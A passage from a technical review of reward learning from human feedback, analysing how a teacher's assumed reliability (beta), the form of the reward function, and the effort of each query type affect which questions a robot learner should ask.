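The simulations used a grid of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward function gave each colour a value. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 if the robot behaves as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. They compared a learner that fitted $\beta$ with one that always assumed $\beta = 1$ and one that knew the true $\beta$.

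When the teacher was very noisy, fitting $\beta$ gave much lower regret than using the default $\beta = 1$, and about the same regret as knowing the true value. When the teacher was more reliable than $\beta = 1$ implies, using the default did almost no harm. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry.

Proposition 1 states that if the teacher never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the most likely ones whatever $\hat\beta$ the learner assumes, but the proof is loose because it considers the reward of the chosen option and leaves out the alternatives. Suppose the teacher correctly picks a trajectory that is better by 0.2. With $\hat\beta = 1$, the true reward gives that answer a probability of 55%, but a reward function that exaggerates the difference to 1 gives it 73%, and is therefore judged more likely. A weaker claim holds for comparisons. For every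 positive $\hat\beta$, reward functions that agree with the answer give it a probability above one half, and those that disagree give it a probability below one half. A learner that sets $\hat\beta$ too low for a good teacher therefore still learns in the right direction, but slowly.

According to Proposition 2, the learner becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises. At zero, the answer doesn't change its belief. As $\hat\beta$ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward function under which the chosen option isn't the best. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence can fall between them. For example, if the learner is 90% sure of one of two rewards and the answer favours the other by a gap of 1, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit at $\hat\beta = 2.2$ before it falls.

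Proposition 3 concerns a teacher who makes a mistake. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by $g$ under the true reward, then

$$P(a \mid r^*, \hat\beta) < \exp(-\hat\beta g)$$

so the ceiling on the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as $\hat\beta$ rises. In a comparison with a gap of 1, the true reward gives a mistaken answer a probability of 27% at $\hat\beta = 1$, 0.7% at 5 and 0.005% at 10.

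This proposition explains most of the result. A learner with too low a $\hat\beta$ needs extra answers, while one with too high a $\hat\beta$ can almost rule out the true reward after a single wrong answer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later paired four kinds of simulated demonstrator, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of $\beta$. Consistent with the proposition, slightly underestimating $\beta$ appeared to be better than overestimating it.

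However, assuming too low a $\beta$ did make the results worse when Ghosal and colleagues measured error in the reward values instead of regret. A cautious learner may therefore act well despite inaccurate values, but the errors could matter if the robot later moves to a place where they affect what it should do.

Designers can also limit the effect of a mistaken answer without knowing $\beta$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model in which the teacher follows the usual choice rule 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Under this model, the teacher has at least a 5% chance of answering a comparison wrongly, so a single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 19.

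### A hundred trajectories

A small example shows how noise affects the choice of query type. Four reward functions are equally likely, so the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and there are 100 possible trajectories. Four are specialists, each worth 2 under a different reward function and 0 under the other three. Two are generalists, one worth 1 under the first two reward functions and the other worth 1 under the last two. The other 94 are worth 0 under all four. The teacher chooses among all 100 when demonstrating and between two when comparing, with the same $\beta$ for both.

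| $\beta$ | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from the best comparison | Chance that the teacher demonstrates the best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.98 bits | 0.94 bits (two generalists) | 99% |
| 1.75 | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits (two specialists) | 24% |
| 1 | 0.07 bits | 0.24 bits (two specialists) | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits (two specialists) | 3% |

At $\beta = 5$ the teacher almost always shows the right specialist, which identifies the reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ the teacher shows one of the 94 worthless trajectories 92% of the time, and the learner gains no information from these because all four reward functions predict them equally well. A comparison between two specialists excludes these trajectories. If one of the two is the right specialist, the teacher picks it 73% of the time even at $\beta = 0.5$.

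Noise also changes which comparison is best. Comparing the generalists splits the four reward functions into two pairs, so the answer is useful whichever function is true. Comparing the specialists tests only two functions, and if neither is true, the teacher has no reason to prefer either trajectory. But if one of them is true, the specialists' rewards differ by 2 instead of 1, which makes the better trajectory easier to pick. This matters more when the teacher is noisy.

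The reversal depends on how many poor options a demonstrator could choose by mistake. With ten trajectories instead of 100, and only four of them worthless, the demonstration would still give slightly more information at $\beta = 0.5$ (0.088 bits against 0.080).

Ghosal and colleagues analyse a similar example with a few bold options, many cautious ones and several independent directions in which the reward could point. Cautious options dilute demonstrations, just as the worthless trajectories did above. Extra directions make comparisons less useful, because each pair tests only one direction and the teacher may not care about it. In the case they plot, the better of the two feedback types changes near $\beta = 1$. They found a similar reversal in the gridworlds when they gave the teacher the same $\beta$ for every feedback type.

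An equal $\beta$ for two types of feedback doesn't mean equal accuracy. In the example, a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ gets a clear comparison right 73% of the time and a demonstration right 3% of the time. This gap makes the result less surprising, although the paper calls it surprising because a demonstration is a choice among so many trajectories. A person who demonstrates well despite the number of alternatives has a high $\beta$ for demonstrations, which has to be estimated from data.

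In the same example, a learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ when the true value is 0.5 requests a demonstration, expecting to gain 1.98 bits of information. The teacher shows the right specialist 2.7% of the time and one of the three wrong specialists 2.9% of the time in total. If the teacher shows a wrong specialist, the learner becomes more than 99.9% sure of the wrong reward. With the correct $\beta$, it would have requested a comparison instead, and the same demonstration would have led it to give the wrong reward a probability of only 48%.

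### Choosing with the wrong beta

The learner uses $\beta$ both to choose queries and to interpret the answers. To separate these effects, Ghosal and colleagues ran four versions of the learner, covering every combination of correct or default values for each purpose. They tested all four with three kinds of simulated teacher.

| True $\beta$ | Default | Where the correct value helped |
|---|---|---|
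| Comparisons 10, stops 1, demonstrations 0.1 | 1 | Mostly in choosing queries |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 | More in interpreting answers than with the teacher above |
| Comparisons highest, all below the default | 10 | In both jobs |

With the teacher in the top row, a learner that knows the correct $\beta$ values prefers comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default does little harm, because it makes the learner trust the comparisons too little. With the teacher in the middle row, the learner mostly requests demonstrations even when it uses the default, so it usually picks the right type of feedback. But it then interprets the demonstrations as if the teacher's $\beta$ were 10, when it is 1.

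According to the abstract, a learner that can choose which type of feedback to request gains a large advantage from an accurate $\beta$. The size of this advantage depends on the teacher. In the top row, $\beta$ is a hundred times higher for comparisons than for demonstrations, so choosing the right type was bound to matter. These results show how much a learner can lose by treating all types as equally reliable, but not how often a real teacher's reliability varies this much between types.

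### Seven people and a fast keyboard

Ghosal and colleagues then tested fitted values with seven people, aged 21 to 58, on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen displayed as a table of points per colour. The study included no emergency stops.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard to give. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, and the screen showed both paths and how many steps each path spent on each colour.

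For each person and reward function, the learner fitted $\beta$ to that person's answers for the other four functions. It then estimated the held-out reward from demonstrations, comparisons, or a mix it selected by information gain. With seven people and five reward functions, there were 35 trials.

| Feedback | Regret with fitted $\beta$, against the default of 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Lower | 0.02 |
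| Comparisons only | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between them | Much lower | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little to gain from modelling their errors. The large improvement when the learner could choose the feedback type fits the simulations. Fitting $\beta$ probably helped by moving the learner from demonstrations to comparisons, but the published results don't show this directly. The paper shows the regrets only in a chart, and its text doesn't give the fitted values of $\beta$ or how often the learner chose each type.

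The p-value of 0.0001 probably overstates the evidence, because five trials from the same person are not independent. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so the learner must have selected from answers already collected instead of choosing questions for people to answer live. The study is reasonable evidence that a learner should trust rushed demonstrations less than leisurely comparisons, but it provides little evidence about demonstrations given at the teacher's own pace.

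The default of 1 was also a fairly weak baseline, because the meaning of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. In a simulation with short-sighted demonstrators, a default of 0.5 performed closer to the fitted learner than 1 did, and a default of 5 performed worse. A designer can therefore get part of the benefit of calibration by choosing a cautious, low default, at least for interpreting demonstrations. But a single default still wouldn't account for comparisons being more reliable than demonstrations.

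### Do demonstrations still come first?

DemPref follows the rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues' results show that this rule can fail, although the researchers make the stronger claim that their results invalidate it. If a person demonstrates badly and compares well, the most informative first question may be a comparison.

DemPref's theorem still holds in a limited sense when the teacher is noisy, because it doesn't require the demonstrations to be good. If the learner has an accurate model of how noisy they are, it gives them little weight. But the theorem doesn't show whether a demonstration is worth requesting, and with a noisy teacher it may not be. If a demonstration takes 15 seconds and provides 0.01 bits, the teacher would do better to spend that time on comparisons.

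The greater danger is a poor demonstration that the learner treats as reliable. Baur and colleagues tested this with a learner that combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops into one belief about the reward. They made one type of feedback very noisy while the learner still assumed it was reliable. For comparisons, the true $\beta$ was 0.01 and the learner assumed 5. For demonstrations, the true $\beta$ was 0.1 and the learner assumed 10. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for roughly the best possible behaviour.

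| What the learner received | Cliff grid: reliable, then noisy | Sparse grid: reliable, then noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59, 47 | 80, 20 |
| Demonstrations only | 80, 15 | 95, 10 |
| All four types, with noisy comparisons | 100, 90 | 100, 90 |
| All four types, with noisy demonstrations | 100, 38 | 100, 50 |

The combined learner handled unreliable comparisons but not unreliable demonstrations. On these grids it had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 records of stops, yet it lost at least half its score when it treated that demonstration as more reliable than it was. On a third grid, a learner that used only demonstrations lost very little, because it had scored poorly even with reliable ones.

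Baur and colleagues changed the noise and the error in the assumed $\beta$ together, so part of each drop in performance would have happened even if the learner had known the true $\beta$. Comparisons with $\beta = 0.01$ are nearly random, so the learner can't learn much from them whatever $\beta$ it assumes. Even so, the results with all four feedback types are a strong argument against starting with a demonstration while assuming a high $\beta$. DemPref is partly protected because it assumes a very low $\beta$ for demonstrations.

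No experiment here asked people to teach one robot with demonstrations first and another with comparisons first. The evidence supports opening with a demonstration if the person can control the robot well, and with a comparison if steering is difficult. Ghosal and colleagues also left out the effort of answering, and including it would usually favour comparisons further. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* accounts for both this effort and the chance that the person doesn't answer.

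### Errors that follow a pattern

A better estimate of how random a teacher's mistakes are might not help if those mistakes are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated biased teachers. Myopic teachers gave too little weight to later rewards, extremal teachers focused on the most intense moment of a trajectory, and optimistic teachers overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

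Fitting $\beta$ reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. With a demonstrator who was both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting $\beta$ can partly compensate for bias because a short-sighted demonstration looks like a somewhat careless one, so the learner gives it less weight. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with myopic comparisons and in a simulated driving task, but the benefit was slight and not significant for myopic emergency stops.

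For myopia, the best-fitting $\beta$ was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value fitted on one reward carried over to another. For optimism, it varied much more. With an extremely myopic teacher, the learner did worse than one with an exact model of the bias, even though the fit was close and consistent. This was because the teacher's behaviour resembled what every candidate reward would produce, so the learner couldn't use it to tell the rewards apart.

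A single number like $\beta$ can reduce the learner's trust in a biased teacher, but it can't represent the direction of the bias. If a person always drives more cautiously than they want the car to, a low $\beta$ makes the learner less certain that they want caution, but gives it no reason to expect that they want bolder driving. Comparisons can help with systematic biases. For example, a teacher's optimism about what will happen next can do little to distort a comparison between two finished trajectories.

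### Estimating reliability without a calibration session

Calibration takes a lot of the teacher's time. In the user study, the learner needed 40 answers about known rewards to interpret 10 about the held-out one. This might be worthwhile if a robot will serve the same person for years, but not for a short session. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it hard to adopt someone else's reward function.

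Even if people can compare paths accurately in the study, they may be less accurate when judging by their own preferences. Participants could find the better of two paths by multiplying step counts by the points in a table, but someone deciding how close a robot arm should come to their laptop has no such table. The $\beta$ fitted to comparisons could therefore be too high for real use, and overestimating $\beta$ is more harmful than underestimating it.

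Instead of calibrating, the learner could estimate reliability while it learns the reward. Ghosal and colleagues mention the possibility of fitting $\beta$ by averaging over the unknown reward. To do this for each query type, the learner would keep a joint belief over the weights and one coefficient per type:

$$P(w, \beta_D, \beta_C \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(w)\,P(\beta_D)\,P(\beta_C) \prod_i P(a_i \mid q_i, w, \beta_{\text{type}(i)})$$

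Fixing the length of $w$ removes the ambiguity of scale. In the example with 100 trajectories, suppose the learner thinks $\beta_D$ is equally likely to be 5 or 0.5. If the teacher demonstrates one of the 94 worthless trajectories, the odds become about 218 to 1 in favour of 0.5. The demonstration gives no information about the reward but is strong evidence that the next question should be a comparison.

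Most recent methods still fix these values in advance. Baur and colleagues point out that a learner could infer the noise in each feedback type, but they set it by hand in their experiments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves estimating $\beta$ to future work, and Larian and colleagues' model has one coefficient for all types. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the largest guaranteed gain whatever the answer, but it assumes the teacher model is known.

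The same gap exists when a robot asks for help with its next action instead of learning a reward. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a robot that chooses among acting alone, offering a few options, accepting corrections and handing over control. It estimates how much uncertainty each would leave and penalises those that demand more of the person. The estimate for handing over control depends only on a preset $\beta$ and the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. If the person steers worse than that $\beta$ implies, the robot will overrate handing over control.

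Other researchers let reliability vary within a query type. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the situation, although the results are preliminary. Like DemPref, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons, but it directs the comparisons at what the demonstrations left unclear, so the quality of the demonstrations determines what the learner asks next.

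Any method that estimates reliability during learning has to distinguish the teacher's mistakes from gaps in the learner's reward model. A demonstration that looks worthless under all four candidate rewards might be excellent under a fifth that the learner hasn't considered. The learner would treat that demonstration as a mistake, lower $\beta_D$, and switch to comparisons between trajectories that differ only in the features it already knows, even though the teacher had just demonstrated the missing feature.

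## Robots that choose their questions, tested on human teachers

A learner that knows every relevant feature can still misread a teacher if its reward function has the wrong form. For example, a teacher may want toppings to cover half of a pizza. A learner that gives each feature a single weight can represent a preference for more coverage or for less, but not for half. In the second study of his thesis, Callaghan tested how the form of the reward function affects what a learner asks and how well it learns.

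His learner chooses among the same four query types as INQUIRE and asks the query with the highest information gain, ignoring cost. He tested it first on simulated teachers and then on eleven people. Fitzgerald and colleagues had tested INQUIRE only on simulated teachers, so his second test gives some idea of what happens when people answer the questions.

### A belief made of particles

INQUIRE refits its weight vectors after every answer, while Callaghan's learner keeps a set of particles, each a complete guess at the teacher's reward function. Every particle has an importance weight, the probability that its guess is right, and these weights add up to 1. After each answer, the learner updates the importance weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose three particles start out equally likely and give the teacher's answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their new importance weights are 0.60, 0.33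 and 0.07. The learner then draws a fresh set of particles in proportion to these weights, so good guesses tend to be copied and bad ones to disappear. Callaghan chose this method because it works for a reward function of any form. But if a mistaken answer eliminates a good guess, redrawing can't restore it unless the program also adds new guesses.

The learner scores a query by estimating how far the answer will move its belief. As written, the formula in the thesis averages the possible new beliefs and then measures the distance from that average to the old belief. This gives zero for every query, because the new beliefs average out to the old one. The program presumably measured the distance for each answer and then averaged the distances, as in the thesis's derivation for INQUIRE.

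### Three forms of reward function

The simplest form, which Callaghan calls Comparative, is the weighted sum used throughout this field. He restricts the weights to between 0 and 1, so he also gives the learner a negated copy of each feature to represent what the teacher wants less of.

The richer form, Comparative+Specific, has a target value for each feature as well as a weight:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_i w_i \exp\big(-|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i(\xi)|\big)$$

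Here $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ in trajectory $\xi$, and $\hat\phi_i$ is the value the teacher wants. If the teacher wants coverage of 0.5, a pizza with that coverage gets the full weight, while one with coverage of 0.8 gets 74% of it. With six features, the learner has to find twelve numbers, a weight and a desired value for each feature.

The third form, Grid, does not learn the targets. It gives each feature three weights that reward closeness to its lowest, middle and highest possible values. Callaghan expected equal weights on two of these points to favour values between them, but the formula doesn't do that. If coverage runs from 0 to 1 and the points at 0 and 0.5 both have a weight of 1, a coverage of 0.25 gets a reward of 1.56, while 0 and 0.5 each get 1.61. For any one feature considered alone, Grid can therefore favour only the lowest, middle or highest value.

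### Demonstrations alone were hard to beat

In the simulated pizza task, every question started with an empty pizza. The learner or teacher added toppings one at a time until the next one would lower the reward. Six features described the result: the average horizontal and vertical position of the toppings, their spread in each direction, the share of the surface they covered, and the smallest gap between them.

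The simulated teachers made no deliberate errors, and each had a reward function of one of the three forms. Callaghan ran ten sessions of 20 questions in each condition. At the end he scored how closely the learner's own pizza matched the teacher's ideal one, with a score near 1 meaning a very close match. The table shows the results when learner and teacher had the same form of reward function.

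| Form of reward function | Labels only | Corrections only | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 0.186 | 0.432 | 0.665 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.285 | 0.355 | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Comparative+Specific | 0.591 | 0.720 | 0.839 | 0.998 | 0.926 |

Choosing the query type was much better than using only comparisons, but it never clearly beat using only demonstrations. Callaghan also tested the six pairings in which the forms didn't match. Compared with the learner that used only demonstrations, the one that chose its query types scored lower in six of the nine pairings, the same in two and higher in one. In that one pairing, scores varied so widely between sessions that the difference (0.630 against 0.584) means little. The gap between 0.926 and 0.998 could also be partly chance, since there were only ten sessions, but most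 of the other pairings differ in the same direction.

According to the thesis abstract, choosing among query types makes learning faster and more robust. That conclusion comes from the INQUIRE experiments, and the pizza results show that it doesn't always hold. If one type is already very informative for a task, adding others gives the learner more ways to ask a less useful question.

The pizza test favours demonstrations, though, because the learner had to reproduce the teacher's ideal pizza from the same empty base on which the teacher had demonstrated it. The learner could do well by copying, without knowing how the teacher would rank two mediocre pizzas. The score doesn't measure that knowledge, although a robot would need it if the kitchen ran out of a topping.

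This may also explain why the learner with the richer form did worse when it chose for itself. Six of the form's twelve numbers are targets, and the other six are weights for how much each target matters. If one pizza can meet all the targets, it is the best pizza whatever the weights are. The learner still gains information by asking about the weights, and comparisons are a good way to do that, but the answers can't improve its score. Information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, including those that don't affect what the learner does.

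Labels probably did badly for a different reason. In the thesis's model, the probability that the teacher approves a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi)) + \exp(-\beta R(\xi))}$$

Every reward is positive with the richer form and the Grid form. At the study's setting of $\beta = 20$, even a trajectory with a reward of 0.1 has a 98% chance of a yes. The learner therefore predicts approval for nearly everything it proposes and assigns little value to asking for a label. The simulated teacher used a stricter standard, halfway between the best and worst rewards it could expect, and raised it as the learner improved. Unless the program shifted the rewards in a way the thesis doesn't describe, these scores are weak evidence of how useful labels could be.

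### The form of the reward changed the questions

The Comparative learner asked mostly for demonstrations in the pizza task, and for some corrections when the teacher had the richer form. The Grid learner also asked mostly for demonstrations and sometimes for corrections. The Comparative+Specific learner began with demonstrations and then moved to comparisons, the order that DemPref fixes in advance.

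In some cases, the form of the learner's reward function also affected the score more than the choice of query type did. With a Comparative teacher and freely chosen queries, the Comparative learner scored 0.999, the richer learner 0.960 and the Grid learner 0.630. Callaghan concludes that a learner does best when its reward function has the same form as the teacher's. This is hard to apply to real people, because nobody knows what form their preferences have. When the form is unknown, he finds that the Comparative form generally does as well as the richer one or slightly better.

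### Eleven people, two tasks

Callaghan then recruited eleven people, with an average age of 24, to teach the Comparative and Comparative+Specific learners in person. He left out the Grid learner because it did poorly in simulation. Each participant taught both learners the pizza task and Lunar Lander, with ten questions per session, and the order of the learners varied between participants. Participants used a mouse to answer questions in the pizza task and a keyboard to give demonstrations and corrections in Lunar Lander.

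Callaghan gave each participant a target pizza arrangement to teach, rather than having them teach their own taste. The learner's features could describe every target. This prevented erratic targets, but it also meant the study didn't test what happens when the learner lacks a feature it needs. Before each session, the participant demonstrated the ideal result, and after each answer Callaghan measured how close the learner's attempts came to it.

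| Task | Comparative learner asked for | Comparative+Specific learner asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Mostly demonstrations | Demonstrations, then mostly comparisons |
| Lunar Lander | Mostly corrections, then comparisons | Demonstrations, then mostly comparisons |

Both learners did well on the pizza task. In Lunar Lander, the Comparative learner improved quickly at first but got worse after it switched to comparisons. The richer learner did better overall, though it stopped improving at about the same stage. Callaghan suggests that participants' answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from.

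The learner may have made this worse by giving those answers too much weight. With $\beta = 20$, a single wrong answer about two flights whose rewards differ by 0.2 shifts the odds by a factor of about 55 in the wrong direction. This would fit Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating $\beta$ does more damage than underestimating it. But Callaghan didn't measure how often people answered wrongly, so human error is only one possible cause.

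The scoring may also have affected the results. In Lunar Lander, a participant's "ideal" flight was one they had steered with a keyboard, so a learner could score badly by landing more smoothly than its teacher. Callaghan also put both learners on a common scale by computing similarity with the richer form's features, which may have favored the richer learner.

At the end of each session, participants watched a series of the learner's attempts and said whether it appeared to learn the goal over time. They rated the two learners about equally, with 64% somewhat agreeing in each case. For the pizza task, 73% at least somewhat agreed about the Comparative learner and 55% about the richer one, a difference of two of the eleven participants. The richer learner nevertheless had better measured results. Callaghan concludes only that neither kind of measure should be relied on alone.

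The study shows that people can teach a learner that switches between four query types. It can't show whether switching helped, because it compared two forms of reward function, and both learners chose their own query types. Nobody taught a learner that used only demonstrations, only comparisons or a fixed order.

### How stored flights changed the choice

The study's most useful result came from a practical problem. Computing Lunar Lander trajectories took minutes per question, too long to keep a participant waiting. Callaghan therefore gave the learner a stored set of 2,200 flights to represent everything the lander could do.

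In the original simulations, which generated flights as needed, the learner almost always asked for demonstrations, whatever the form of its reward function. With people and the stored set, its choices were much more varied. When Callaghan reran the simulations with the stored flights, the learner chose roughly the same mix of types as it had with people, so the variety came from the stored set rather than the human teachers. Performance in the simulations also fell noticeably, so the more varied questions did not indicate better learning.

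How much a demonstration reveals depends on the set of flights the learner considers. Suppose 1,024 reward functions are equally likely, which makes 10 bits of uncertainty, and the teacher makes no errors. If the learner can consider enough flights that each reward function has a different best one, a demonstration identifies the reward function and provides 10 bits. If it uses a stored set in which only 16 flights are best for any reward function, and each is best for 64 of them, a demonstration provides 4 bits. The remaining 6 bits have to come from other types of query, such as comparisons.

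A learner with a large set may also keep asking for demonstrations because it assumes the teacher is slightly random. When many flights are nearly as good as the best one, the learner expects a somewhat different flight each time and counts each as new evidence. With a small set, it can predict that the teacher will repeat the same flight.

The earlier example with 100 trajectories showed that adding alternatives doesn't always raise a demonstration's estimated value. Extra trajectories raise it when they are the best choice under some reward function and the learner models the teacher as likely to find them. They lower it when they mainly give the teacher more ways to make mistakes.

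INQUIRE has the same weakness, since it also estimates information gain from a sample of trajectories. A designer could check for this by doubling the sample and seeing whether the learner still picks the same feedback types. Deciding which trajectories to include is harder. The sample should consist of trajectories that the teacher could demonstrate, and a person at a keyboard can't fly most of the landings that an optimiser can find.

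### What the questions cost people

Callaghan's learner ignored the teacher's effort, and INQUIRE used only illustrative values for it. Koppol and two colleagues had measured how people experience different query types a year before INQUIRE appeared. All three later worked on INQUIRE.

The researchers recruited 144 people online. Half worked on Lunar Lander and half on image captions, and everyone answered five questions of each type. Depending on the question, Lunar Lander participants flew the craft with four keys, rated a video of a flight thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, or marked the best part of a flight with a slider. The caption task had matching versions, such as typing a caption for a demonstration. While answering, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, because slower reactions suggest the main task is taking more attention.

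| Measure | Lunar Lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Comparisons took longer than demonstrations or labels, and marking took longest | Marking took longest |
| Mental effort | Marking was hardest, and comparisons were harder than labels | Marking was hardest |
| Frustration | Marking was most frustrating | Marking was most frustrating |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and labels than for comparisons or marking | Highest for demonstrations, then labels |
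| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, label, marking | Label, comparison, demonstration, marking |

These results conflict with INQUIRE's assumption that a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison and four times as much as a label. In Lunar Lander, also one of INQUIRE's test tasks, demonstrations took people less time than comparisons and were the most popular type of feedback. One likely reason is that a comparison requires watching two flights, while a demonstration requires flying only one. INQUIRE's cost for a correction is harder to check, because marking the best part of a flight is a different task from changing it.

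The demonstrations were short and needed only four keys, so they were much easier than moving a robot arm. When people taught the robot Simon by hand, demonstrations took far longer than labels. In the reaction test, people were slower to notice the pink circle while giving demonstrations than while giving labels, even though they didn't rate demonstrations as significantly harder. In the caption task, they reacted fastest during the marking questions, which they rated as the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that these questions lasted longer and gave people more time to respond to the circle.

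Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, reviewed how researchers measure the burden of teaching. Most use time, which leaves out other parts of the burden, or self-reports of mental load, which vary enormously from person to person. Cui, Koppol and colleagues call for one set of measures that works for every query type. They also found no work that had directly tested whether differences in ease or mental load affect what the learner learns.

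### Newer measurements

Two user studies by the same group at MIT allow a more direct comparison of query types on a robot arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares the workload of twelve people who answered comparison questions on a screen with that of twelve who guided an arm by hand. In both groups, the robot explained which feature it was unsure about.

| Workload score | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand | p-value |
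|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparisons removed nearly all the physical work, but there is no good evidence that they were easier in other ways. With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The scores also cover whole sessions of 20 comparisons or six demonstrations, so they don't measure the workload per question. The group that gave demonstrations may also have been under little strain. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which reports the original demonstration study, describes the workload as generally low, perhaps because people had no time pressure and no explicit feedback on their performance.

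Answering many comparisons can be very tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should move around them. The full set had 153 pairs of videos, and participants compared about 41 pairs before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. A questionnaire about the same preferences took just over 4 minutes, and free comments, spoken or typed, took just over 6. Participants rated the comparisons as more of a burden than the comments on every part of the workload questionnaire. The study used an exhaustive list of pairs, and a learner that picked only informative ones would need fewer. Still, the results show that a comparison can take considerable time and effort even when the answer is a single click.

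In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people took an average of 27 seconds to answer each of a robot's queries, but 9 seconds for each behaviour they chose to try out themselves. They tried about 73 behaviours and answered about 15 queries, so exploration took longer in total.

How much effort a question takes also depends on how the learner asks it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, naming the feature to focus on significantly reduced the workload of comparisons, but the method for choosing the pairs made no difference to it. *CRED* (2026), however, found that people rated comparisons as less mentally demanding when its method generated them. Assuming that all comparisons take the same effort ignores these differences.

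The effort a demonstration takes depends just as much on the controls. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), twelve students needed less practice to feel ready to guide a robot arm by hand than to operate it remotely. People need this practice only once, so a learner should count it before requesting a first demonstration but not before later ones. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) found that people reported a higher workload when controlling a task than when watching one. The people watching didn't have to judge what they saw, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the popularity of demonstrations in the study by Koppol and colleagues.

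### Failed attempts and disputed errors

A demonstration may also take several attempts. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations, and many complained about the joystick. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each usable demonstration takes on average at least 1.5 times as long as a single attempt.

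Errors in comparisons are harder to count because a person may disagree with the reward function used to check their answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs in which most labellers preferred the behaviour with the lower true reward, even though the screen displayed the rewards for reference. The higher-scoring behaviour could look clumsy or indirect. A learner that treated these answers as mistakes would underestimate its teacher's reliability, when the fault lay in the researchers' reward function.

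### What different costs would do to the choice

In the sixteen-candidate example, the best order used all three types of feedback, but the measured times could change that. Suppose a comparison there takes 18 seconds, twice as long as a label, because the teacher has to watch two trajectories instead of one. With four candidates left, a comparison would then give 0.056 bits per second and a label 0.090, so the learner would go straight from the demonstration to labels and never ask for a comparison.

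Hand-guided demonstrations could change the order in the other direction, especially for someone who tires easily or can't move the arm. No single estimate of the effort and time each feedback type takes would suit both that person and someone playing Lunar Lander with four keys. A designer would do better to time a few answers of each type on the actual interface, including failed attempts and the wait while the learner computes its next question. Callaghan's original simulation would have made people wait minutes for each question, and none of the scoring rules so far would have counted that wait.

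Giving feedback can also take more effort as a session goes on. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues was so tired after the comparisons that the next method, giving free comments, also seemed to take a lot of effort. A learner that assumes a fixed effort for each type of feedback would not account for this, because the effort of answering a question depends partly on how many came before it.

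## Adaptive feedback selection: choosing where to ask as well as how

The scoring rules described so far assume that the teacher answers every query, and INQUIRE can only ask about the robot's current state. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) removes both restrictions. Its method, adaptive feedback selection (AFS), first chooses which states to ask about, then chooses a query type, allowing for the chance that the teacher declines. A longer paper, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, followed in December 2024, and a February 2026 journal version added tests with people.

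The robot already has a reward function for its task, such as crossing a room quickly, but that function leaves out side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way. AFS learns a penalty for these side effects and adds it to the task reward. A designer can weight either term more heavily, but the experiments used equal weights.

The penalty for an action in a given state is 0 if the action does no harm, −5 for a mild side effect and −10 for a severe one. The learner therefore sorts actions into three categories, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The learner doesn't keep a probability distribution over reward weights, so it can't predict information gain as INQUIRE does.

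### Seven query types, three labels

AFS turns every answer into labels for particular actions.

| Query type | What the teacher does | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action picked at random | Accepted: harmless. Rejected: severe |
| Annotated approval | Also says how bad a rejected action is | The stated severity |
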